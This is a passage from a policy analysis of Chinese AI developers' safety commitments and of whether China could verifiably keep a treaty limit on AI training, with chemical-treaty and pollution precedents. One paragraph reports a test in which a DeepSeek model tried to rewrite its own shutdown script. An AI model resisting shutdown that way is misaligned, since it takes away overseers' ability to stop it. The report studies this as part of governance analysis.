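Singer finds that some of the wording in the Chinese commitments is identical to the Seoul text, but that they cover data security and open-source releases more than the Seoul commitments, which centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model reaches one. A company could therefore arguably keep the Chinese commitments and still release a model that had done badly in its own tests. They may carry more weight inside China, because the industry ministry guides the alliance that organised them, and the alliance's earlier recommendations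 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by late 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also describes compliance elsewhere as patchy. A slightly expanded version of the Chinese commitments appeared in July 2025, this time without DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence may mean little, because the new text may have been a work plan rather than a new pledge, and DeepSeek and others had reportedly just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

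In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published risk ratings from tests of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, one model posed a "controllable" risk, three a low risk and nine a medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT has anonymised most of its results, so customers and foreign governments cannot tell which company has a problem.

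DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a twelve-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Separating the decisions makes sense because a company can shut down an online service but cannot recall a downloaded file. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models.

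The comparison seems designed to measure how much danger a release would add. If so, it is a sensible test for one company, but it sets no fixed limit for the industry, because DeepSeek can publish something stronger whenever a competitor does.

About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 per cent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. The result probably did not prompt the policy, since a company would normally need more than a week to write one. "Systemic risk" is also a term in the European Union's AI law, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind.

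### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, collected evidence on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on an American school scale with a top score of 4.3. The table compares the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which came first, and xAI, the lowest-scoring American company.

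| What the experts graded | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, including by outsiders | F | F | F | C+ | D- |
| Current harms: benchmark results, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Published safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D |
| Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | F | F | F | D+ | F |
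| Company structure and protection of whistleblowers | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Openness about models, risks and incidents | D | D | D- | B+ | D |
| Overall score | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.47 (F) | 2.66 (C+) | 0.65 (F) |

The Chinese companies did worst on testing and on long-term control. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, none of the three had published its own safety framework or a whistleblower policy. The reviewers thought that Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They called leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

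The institute based these grades mainly on public documents, so it could not always tell whether a company had bad practices or had simply not disclosed what it does. Of the three Chinese companies, only Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire. The index also leaves out Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, and it came out too early to include DeepSeek's new policy.

The French developer Mistral also received a low grade, scoring 0.33, below all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The gap between these companies and a Chinese developer that has never made such a promise is therefore smaller than it was in 2024.

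### Zhipu's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards first, and in the meantime only selected security partners would get access to the most sensitive functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knows of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

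The danger seems to have been real. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though both did better on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. A month earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated the previous model's safeguards and security as mixed.

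Zhipu had helped create the problem. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, the company says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, so a treaty limit on the size of the initial training run might have missed it.

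A two-week delay can help defenders by giving maintainers of open-source software some time to fix flaws, of which Zhipu said its models had found 2,436 across 269 projects. The delay does much less to stop later misuse, because users can retrain a downloaded model to ignore its safeguards. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3. Just before the weights were due on 28 August, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) described experts as divided over whether they would help attackers or defenders more. By contrast, Anthropic has never released the weights of Mythos, a general-purpose model that is also unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and still limited access to it months after announcing it.

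Two other delays are not examples of restraint, because the companies want to finish the models but cannot. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but now aims for the end of the year, and new US chip rules could push it into 2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 if the company loses all access to computing power abroad. These dates come from unnamed insiders.

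### What the authorities have built

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to study it. The association is a network of existing organisations, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University, where it has its address. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

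The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself, although some of its members do. Its leaders say the government supports it, and AI Frontiers reports that a planning agency official has publicly confirmed this. In late 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a voice in international discussions, but they also believe several of the association's leaders are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

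By July 2026 its members had become more capable. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the best-equipped organisation in China for testing frontier models. But the laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might test, and they found little public evidence that it can demand access to an unreleased model or that a bad result would block a release. If DeepSeek or Alibaba refused to show it a new model, the laboratory would probably have to accept that.

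The frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities are voluntary too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025, and DeepSeek's new policy refers to the red lines in that framework's second version. A national standards committee has issued a separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes loss of human control among its risks, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. The binding rules mostly concern content and data.

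On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founders included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and in August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

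So far, the organisation has focused more on spreading AI than on limiting it. Graylin and colleagues describe its main work as training people and building computing infrastructure in developing countries. Some observers see it as a rival to the United Nations' work on AI and a way for China to set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others point out that it offers much the same help as a fund the UN has proposed. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that its members have accepted a limit on training or releasing models.

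Xi opened the Shanghai conference the next day and, according to the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can mean politically obedient, secure against hackers or free of foreign technology. The explicit reference to "loss of control" was new, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* interprets it as AI systems themselves going wrong.

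Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements going back to 2023. MIRI, an American research group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, selected encouraging statements, so its list is weak evidence of how often Chinese leaders think about the subject. The Shanghai speech also urged countries to encourage open-source AI. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

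### Four explanations for holding back

Concern about catastrophic risk is only one possible reason for apparent restraint. The state also controls political content, many companies lack chips, and caution can be good for business. The table shows how well each explanation fits the main cases.

| Case | Catastrophic risk | Political content | Too few chips | Commercial caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
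| Safety pledges, 2024 | Possible, but signing was cheap | Weak for the Seoul pledge | Weak | Strong: pledges reassure customers and officials |
| GLM-5.3 weights delayed | Plausible, and the company's stated reason | Weak | Weak, because the model was finished | Plausible: publicity and fear of new rules |
| DeepSeek's separate approval for weights | Plausible, but untried | Weak | Weak | Plausible: foreign regulators and a planned listing |
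| GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 late | No sign of it | No sign of it | Strong | Weak |
| Alibaba keeping some models closed | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong: it sells access through its cloud |
| Chatbots refusing political questions | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong: a company must comply to stay in business |
| Xi's statements and the new organisation | Plausible | Plausible, since "control" is ambiguous | Plausible: a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down | Plausible: they help Chinese AI win users abroad |

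The GLM-5.3 delay is the hardest to interpret. If customers could pay for the hosted model in the meantime, the delay cost Zhipu little, and saying that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately is good publicity. The Trump administration was also considering ways to regulate open models, and Zhipu had recently attended meetings where Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, so it may have wanted to show that companies could manage releases themselves. Zhipu may also have been concerned about the risk, since it could have published the weights at once, as Chinese developers usually had.

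People who spoke to developers in Shanghai doubted that such concern is common. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and give little priority to loss of control. Regulators care mainly about information security and political content. Developers said they faced no government pressure to keep weights private and described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision. Several also argued that US chip controls make AI less safe, because a company with few chips will use them for training rather than testing. That argument suits companies that want more chips, but it is plausible that a shortage can make a model both weaker and less carefully tested.

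The evidence that would separate the four explanations partly exists, though little of it is public.

If Moonshot obtained enough computing power and still delayed Kimi K4, the chip shortage would no longer explain the delay. Cloud providers have records of what each customer rents.

CAICT and the internet regulator know which tests a model failed. Stopping a release over a model's answers about Taiwan would be political control, while stopping one because the model gave instructions for making a pathogen would suggest concern about catastrophe. CAICT could help distinguish these cases by naming the models in its results.

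Zhipu's accounts may eventually show whether customers left or paid more during a delay, but the effect of a two-week delay would be hard to find in half-yearly figures. DeepSeek's separate approvals could be more informative. If DeepSeek sells access to a model but withholds the weights, it may be protecting either the public or its revenue. If it withholds both, revenue is a poor explanation for the decision.

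The best evidence of restraint over catastrophic risk would be that a company wrote down a limit before testing, found that its model exceeded it, and held the model back while a rival released a similar one. DeepSeek's policy could produce records of this, but they would be internal. Zhipu presumably has records of what it tested and changed in August, and publishing them would show whether the two weeks made any difference.

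### Can critics inside China make a company hold back?

American developers face lawsuits, campaigners, investigative journalists and sometimes opposition from their own staff. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that Chinese developers face almost no such pressure because the state has removed the means to organise it. Since 2012 the authorities have crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a planned national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

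Wang warns against taking the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI at face value. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Censorship probably explains some of this difference, but the survey cannot show how much. Wang accepts that people may also like AI because they find it cheap and useful.

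The essay includes some contrary evidence. People in China complain online about fraud, bad products and lost jobs, and a Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. The state also restricts chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. In Wang's view, the state decides for itself how to deal with such worries and does not let the public become an independent source of pressure.

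An older case suggests that the press can sometimes get a company to respond quickly. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation into how delivery apps' algorithms kept shortening the time allowed for each order, which pushed riders to speed and run red lights. The article spread widely online, and within about a day Alibaba's delivery service Ele.me promised a button that would let customers give riders extra minutes, while its rival Meituan promised riders more flexibility. Many people complained that Ele.me was passing its responsibility to customers. In 2021 regulators told the platforms to relax their algorithms. Public anger had an effect in this case, on an issue where the government was also willing to act.

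Scientists can also warn about catastrophic risk in terms familiar in the West. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and notes that Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, signed a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments. Both remain prominent, and Yao helps lead the government-backed safety association. The authorities evidently tolerate such warnings much more than criticism of surveillance. The warnings may have influenced Xi's language, but no company is known to have held back a model because of them.

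Staff have even less protection. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who reported a sexual assault. An employee worried about a dangerous model could reasonably expect worse, particularly if officials wanted the model too. The delivery algorithms affected millions of riders and customers, who could see the problem and tell a journalist, but only a few engineers and managers would know about a training run that broke a treaty.

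## Would a signed limit on AI hold inside China?

Even if China's leaders sign a limit on training runs and intend to keep it, their order still has to reach the few engineers and managers who can start a run. Officials at several levels in between may have reasons not to enforce it.

### From signature to laboratory

China has already turned a treaty into limits on individual companies. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes how China carries out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out gases that damage the ozone layer. China joined in 1991 and set up a leading group in which the environmental regulator works with seventeen ministries and agencies. The regulator caps production of each gas and divides the total into quotas. Companies apply for a quota and register what they make, sell and use, and local officials inspect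 them. A ceiling on AI training could work similarly, with licences for large runs in place of quotas.

| Level | Who might gain from evasion | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Leaders who want an advantage, or fear that Washington is cheating | Foreign intelligence services and a few senior officials |
| Ministries | Agencies that answer for growth, technology or defence | Rival agencies |
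| Provinces and cities | Officials who want jobs, tax revenue and a local champion | Central inspectors, if they come |
| Company | Founders, managers and investors | Staff, cloud providers and chip suppliers |

Central and local governments have conflicting interests in enforcing a signed limit, because the central government would answer to other countries for a breach while city governments would bear much of the cost of preventing one. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another that has different aims and knows more about what is happening.

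Officials may also gain reasons to hide a breach the longer it goes unreported. A city government that discovers an oversized training run late may keep quiet, because reporting it would mean admitting that it had supervised the company badly. A ministry that later learns of the run and the city's silence may also hesitate to report them, because both would embarrass it in front of its superiors.

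### The critique of "A Narrow Path"

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years. It would also ban AIs that improve other AIs and require licences for models above a certain size. Each country would have a regulator, largely independent of politicians, that could halt a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company.

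The main objection from a critic of the plan in 2025 was that China has no independent regulators. Its agencies answer to the party, and ministries, local governments and favoured companies can all put pressure on them. The critic cites a failed attempt to regulate electricity independently in the early 2000s, and Ant's cancelled listing. Chinese AI regulators also tend to work in campaigns, bursts of inspection and punishment that follow a signal from above. In the critic's scenario, a regulator first enforces the treaty properly, then overlooks an under-reported run and a doctored test, and eventually finds that a developer is close to a forbidden capability. The critic proposes asking for technical competence, openness and outside oversight instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry.

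Another weakness is that a city could protect a favored local developer by influencing safety assessments or delaying inspections. The critic suggests sending central inspectors who bypass local officials, and accepting foreign help with equipment and training. The foreign help would also give outsiders a diplomatic way to observe what local officials are doing.

*A Narrow Path* would also have companies check themselves through review boards and compliance staff. The critic doubts that such staff could stand up to management in China, citing Pinduoduo, a shopping company whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps. The critic suggests using the party committees inside companies as an internal check, provided that the party itself cares about AI safety. Limits on computing power may also become easier to get around as developers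 learn to build capable models with less of it.

Relying on a company's party committee is probably the weakest of the remedies. A private company's committee usually reports to the local party organisation, so it may share the city's interest in protecting the company. Its secretary may also be an executive, as at ByteDance in 2018. The critic cites research that links party involvement to more transparent food-safety regulation. But the party may have less reason to restrain AI developers, because it might welcome an unusually capable model, while tainted food embarrasses it.

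The critic's greatest worry is that national leaders will change their minds. While China depends on foreign chips and markets, breaking a treaty would be expensive. Once it can make enough good chips itself, the cost falls. North Korea stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it was able to develop weapons, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a priority. (The American withdrawal was open and lawful, so it is a precedent for leaving a treaty rather than for cheating on one.)

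The critic would therefore offer rewards from the start, including advanced chips, access to markets, a prominent role in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe advanced AI, and would impose sanctions for a breach. Chips would lose their value as a reward just as the temptation to break the agreement grew. Access to foreign customers would stay valuable for longer, because China cannot replace them by building factories.

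### The claim that Beijing would sign in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write that "Beijing intends to cheat" and that it wants arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to deny China chips and other technology and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

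Dodge and Hochberg's case depends partly on their argument that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. This describes the imbalance in outside checks reasonably well, since no Chinese court could force the leadership to comply. But a party with that much control over developers could presumably make them follow the treaty too. The disagreement is therefore about what the leaders want, and Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese document or statement showing a plan to cheat.

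The claim that China is behind is better supported. A limit near the frontier would constrain American developers first. But China could then benefit without cheating, at least until its own developers reached the limit. Treaty partners would learn little from China's compliance before that point, because China would have given up almost nothing to comply.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue from history, citing Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. The Soviet record was mixed. Moscow continued a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban, but under a 1987 treaty it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors check. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, so better detection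 would not have helped much, and a treaty that nobody is willing to enforce would fail with any partner.

They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and because computing time, model weights and talent cannot be capped. Yet their alternative requires keeping advanced chips out of China, and they concede that some chips get past today's export controls. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, the same records could help verify a treaty. Verification would also require counting chips made in China, which is harder.

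The main reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that central control can make compliance quicker. The critic of *A Narrow Path* accepts this, noting that strong national mandates and party organisations could build safety commitments into Chinese laboratories if the leadership genuinely supported them. DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently registered their exports within a week of a new rule. By contrast, the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 and never ratified it. But Chinese leaders could use the same control to reverse course quickly and quietly, so quick compliance would be poor evidence of lasting commitment.

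### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is an ozone-damaging gas once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a paper from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, above the average for 2002 to 2012, even though governments were reporting almost no production. Polluted air arriving in Hawaii pointed to a source in eastern Asia.

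Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, concluded that eastern China was responsible for about half of the worldwide increase (40 to 60 per cent), and possibly more. They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the gas travels. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with a margin of error of 3,000 tonnes, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

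Two more studies followed in 2021. The table gives their central estimates from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). The middle figure for the world also includes 2018.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7.2 | 15 | 5 |
| World | 56 | 70 | 52 |

The fall in eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall, though the true share could be from 30 to 90 per cent. Scientists have not located the other sources, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

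The motive was almost certainly profit. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought chemical samples in China and found CFC-11 in the mixtures that foam makers used. It suggested that companies had gone back to the banned gas because China was phasing out a legal substitute, which had become expensive. Yang explains that regulators watched about 50 licensed chemical producers closely, but lacked the resources to watch the many small foam companies as closely. They also did not expect anyone to start using CFC-11 again, so they had no procedure for finding it.

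At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation condemned the EIA's report as baseless accusations. By November the delegation was calling China's monitoring system "extremely weak". The Chinese government gave its official response in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated.

- Inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. They fined six for using CFC-11, a total of 1.4 million yuan.
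- They closed three hidden factories in 2018 and 2019, including one behind a seafood workshop.
- From June 2019, teams of officials stayed at all 16 plants that generated the main raw material as a by-product, working in two-week shifts.
- Chemical companies set up a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reporting illegal production or use.
- The government planned its own network of atmospheric monitoring stations, with construction to start in 2021.

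The fines averaged about 233,000 yuan, which would hardly deter a large company. Inspectors seized about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the hidden factories, while air measurements implied thousands of tonnes of extra emissions a year. They later found bigger users, including a company that had illegally bought and used 849.5 tonnes, according to Cooling Post. In 2024 China raised the penalties substantially.

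Emissions clearly fell, but the crackdown may not explain all of the decline. Production in eastern China seems to have started falling during 2017 and 2018, and NOAA's report came out only in May 2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) says only that "perhaps" timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government prevented a serious delay to the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty's members never formally held China responsible or penalised it.

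### False air-pollution figures

The CFC-11 producers hid from their government, and local officials in China have also hidden pollution from Beijing. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* explains that local party leaders can miss a promotion because of bad environmental results, so they have a reason to alter the figures they report to their superiors.

China began to automate its air monitoring stations in 2014, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a class of small airborne particles, rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch and stayed higher, though they should have changed little if the earlier figures had been honest. Reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the cities, according to the American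 Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), so the problem extended well beyond a few bad officials.

Between late 2015 and 2017, Beijing also sent central inspection teams to each province for about a month. Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, report that the teams punished more than 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. This campaign-style enforcement reduced pollution temporarily. At coal power plants, sulphur dioxide levels fell by 25 to 27 per cent during an inspection, then returned to their old level within about two months. Karplus and Wu later estimated that levels fell by 25 to 52 per cent and that 54 to 62 per cent of this reduction disappeared after the inspectors left.

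Plants that answered to the central government, which had ordered the crackdown, went back to polluting fastest. City officials had little authority over these plants once the inspectors left. Karplus and Wu take this as a sign that the central government may be unable or unwilling to keep up the pressure, which weakens the common view that Beijing means well and the provinces are selfish. City officials could likewise have little authority over a national AI champion with friends in a ministry.

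However, Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*, found that some improvements in city air, mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide levels, lasted after the first round of inspections. They studied whole cities rather than individual power plants, so the two findings could both be right.

### Foreign inspectors at nuclear sites

The critic of *A Narrow Path* sees China's civil nuclear industry as a model because its regulators work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1985, China offered to open "some" of its civilian sites to inspection, which surprised other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The inspection agreement took effect in September 1989.

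The IAEA's inspections in China cover very little. China is one of five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects only selected facilities in those states. In 2019 the Chinese sites were one power reactor, one research reactor and one enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Peace, and the agency does not publish how many inspections it carries out there. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that China was operating 59 power reactors by July 2025. The IAEA's (2024) description of safeguards in these states refers only to declared material in selected facilities, which leaves out anything a government has not offered.

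China also invites foreign experts to review its nuclear safety regulator. A team of 24 did so in 2025, and the IAEA's recommendations included a documented process for planning inspections. Such reviews can make a regulator more competent, but the reviewers advise a willing host and do not look for hidden activity.

The nuclear precedent is therefore weaker than the critic suggests. Chinese authorities have worked with foreign inspectors for decades without a crisis, but that is no evidence that they would let inspectors choose which sites to enter, as an AI limit might require.

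### When the state's own word is in doubt

China's own reported figures are in dispute in another case under the Montreal Protocol. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The protocol's Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as possible. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (December 2024) estimated from air measurements that the world emitted 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times as much as countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China were also substantially higher than China had reported for 2020 to 2022.

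A few large chemical plants, about two dozen of them in China, probably produce most of the gas, so small hidden workshops cannot explain this. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that a well-run incinerator can destroy 99.9 per cent of the gas at little cost. The factories may be releasing it and telling officials they destroyed it, or the officials may know and report false figures anyway. The air measurements cannot show which explanation is right.

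China says it is complying. An embassy spokesman told Inside Climate News that the country had "made solid efforts of compliance" (*Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant in Violation of an International*). An environment ministry official who works on the protocol told Undark (2023) that the ministry was looking into the issue.

Dodge and Hochberg rely more on trade, where they say China takes the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. The clearest recent example that supports them is China's promise to the United States in January 2020 to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. China blamed the pandemic, the global recession and disrupted supply chains. These obstacles were real, but they do not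 easily explain the whole shortfall.

The wider trade record is more mixed. China had defended its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, as conservation, but it removed them in early 2015 after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. When a panel found in 2020 that some US tariffs on China broke the rules, the United States avoided the ruling by appealing to a body that could no longer hear cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges. Both governments have kept expensive trade promises selectively, which is a reason to expect trouble with an AI limit but does not show that China would sign one in bad faith.

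### Which lessons carry over to AI?

A limit on AI would face almost the same conflict between central and local government. A city would have more reason to protect a leading AI developer than a foam workshop, and it would probably control some of the records an inspector needs.

A limit on AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because there are few frontier developers and very large data centres. China kept officials permanently at 16 chemical plants with 320 people over seven shifts, or about three people per plant at a time. At the same rate, 50 large data centres would need roughly 150 people on duty, though they would have to be more specialised. Permanent supervision would also suit AI better than month-long inspection campaigns. Provincial governments learned the details of the pollution inspections up to six weeks in advance, and a developer with that much warning could delay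 its training run. But the HFC-23 case suggests that having few sites to watch is not enough, since two dozen known factories had a cheap way to comply and apparently still failed to.

Violations of an AI limit would be much harder to detect than the CFC-11 emissions were. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure CFC-11 without China's cooperation because the wind carried it to them. A training run emits nothing comparable that can be measured across a border, so treaty partners would need other methods, many of which depend on Chinese cooperation. Even for CFC-11, five years passed between the first rise in emissions and the report that exposed it, which is a long time in AI development, given that ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

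A violation discovered late would also be harder to correct with AI than with CFC-11. Officials could demolish a CFC-11 factory, although the gas already trapped in new foam will keep leaking for years. A finished AI model can be copied in hours, and its developers would still know how to build it after the company was fined.

The biggest difference is in what the leaders want. Nobody in Beijing had a strategic reason to protect illegal foam makers, so once the evidence was public, enforcing the treaty served the central government's interest in its reputation. With advanced AI, the leaders might themselves be tempted to cheat, and neither central inspectors nor party committees would stop them.

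An agreement on hacking may be a better guide to that situation. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had dropped sharply, although the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. By November 2018, with a trade war under way, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was accusing China of breaking the deal, which China denied. If the American account is right, China kept its promise for a while and then broke it as relations worsened. That fits the critic's fear of later defection better than Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing would cheat from the start.

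## How can treaty partners judge whether China is keeping to a limit?

The 2015 hacking agreement applied only to thefts that a government carried out or knowingly supported. American officials therefore had to connect a hacker to the Chinese state before they could call a theft a breach. Negotiators could write a limit on AI that doesn't require this step, but other governments would still want to know who was behind a breach before choosing a response.

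### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. International courts apply most of the articles as established law, although they are not a treaty. Four articles matter most for an AI developer.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
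| 4 | Any organ of the state, central or local | A city government falsifies inspection records |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise government authority | An institute with legal power to license training runs approves a forbidden one |
| 8 | People or companies acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry tells a developer to train an oversized model |
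| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | Leaders defend a private run and order it to continue |

Article 8 is hard to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for all their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of those operations. By this standard, owning part of a company is not enough. State-linked investors own roughly 5 per cent of DeepSeek and have almost none of the votes, which falls far short of effective control. Even a wholly state-owned developer's training run would be attributed to the state under Article 8 only if the state had used its position to make the run happen.

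A government's knowledge of a company's conduct does not by itself make that conduct the state's own act either. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, Chinese officials tolerated the copying, but China would be at fault for failing to stop the companies only if it had a duty to stop them.

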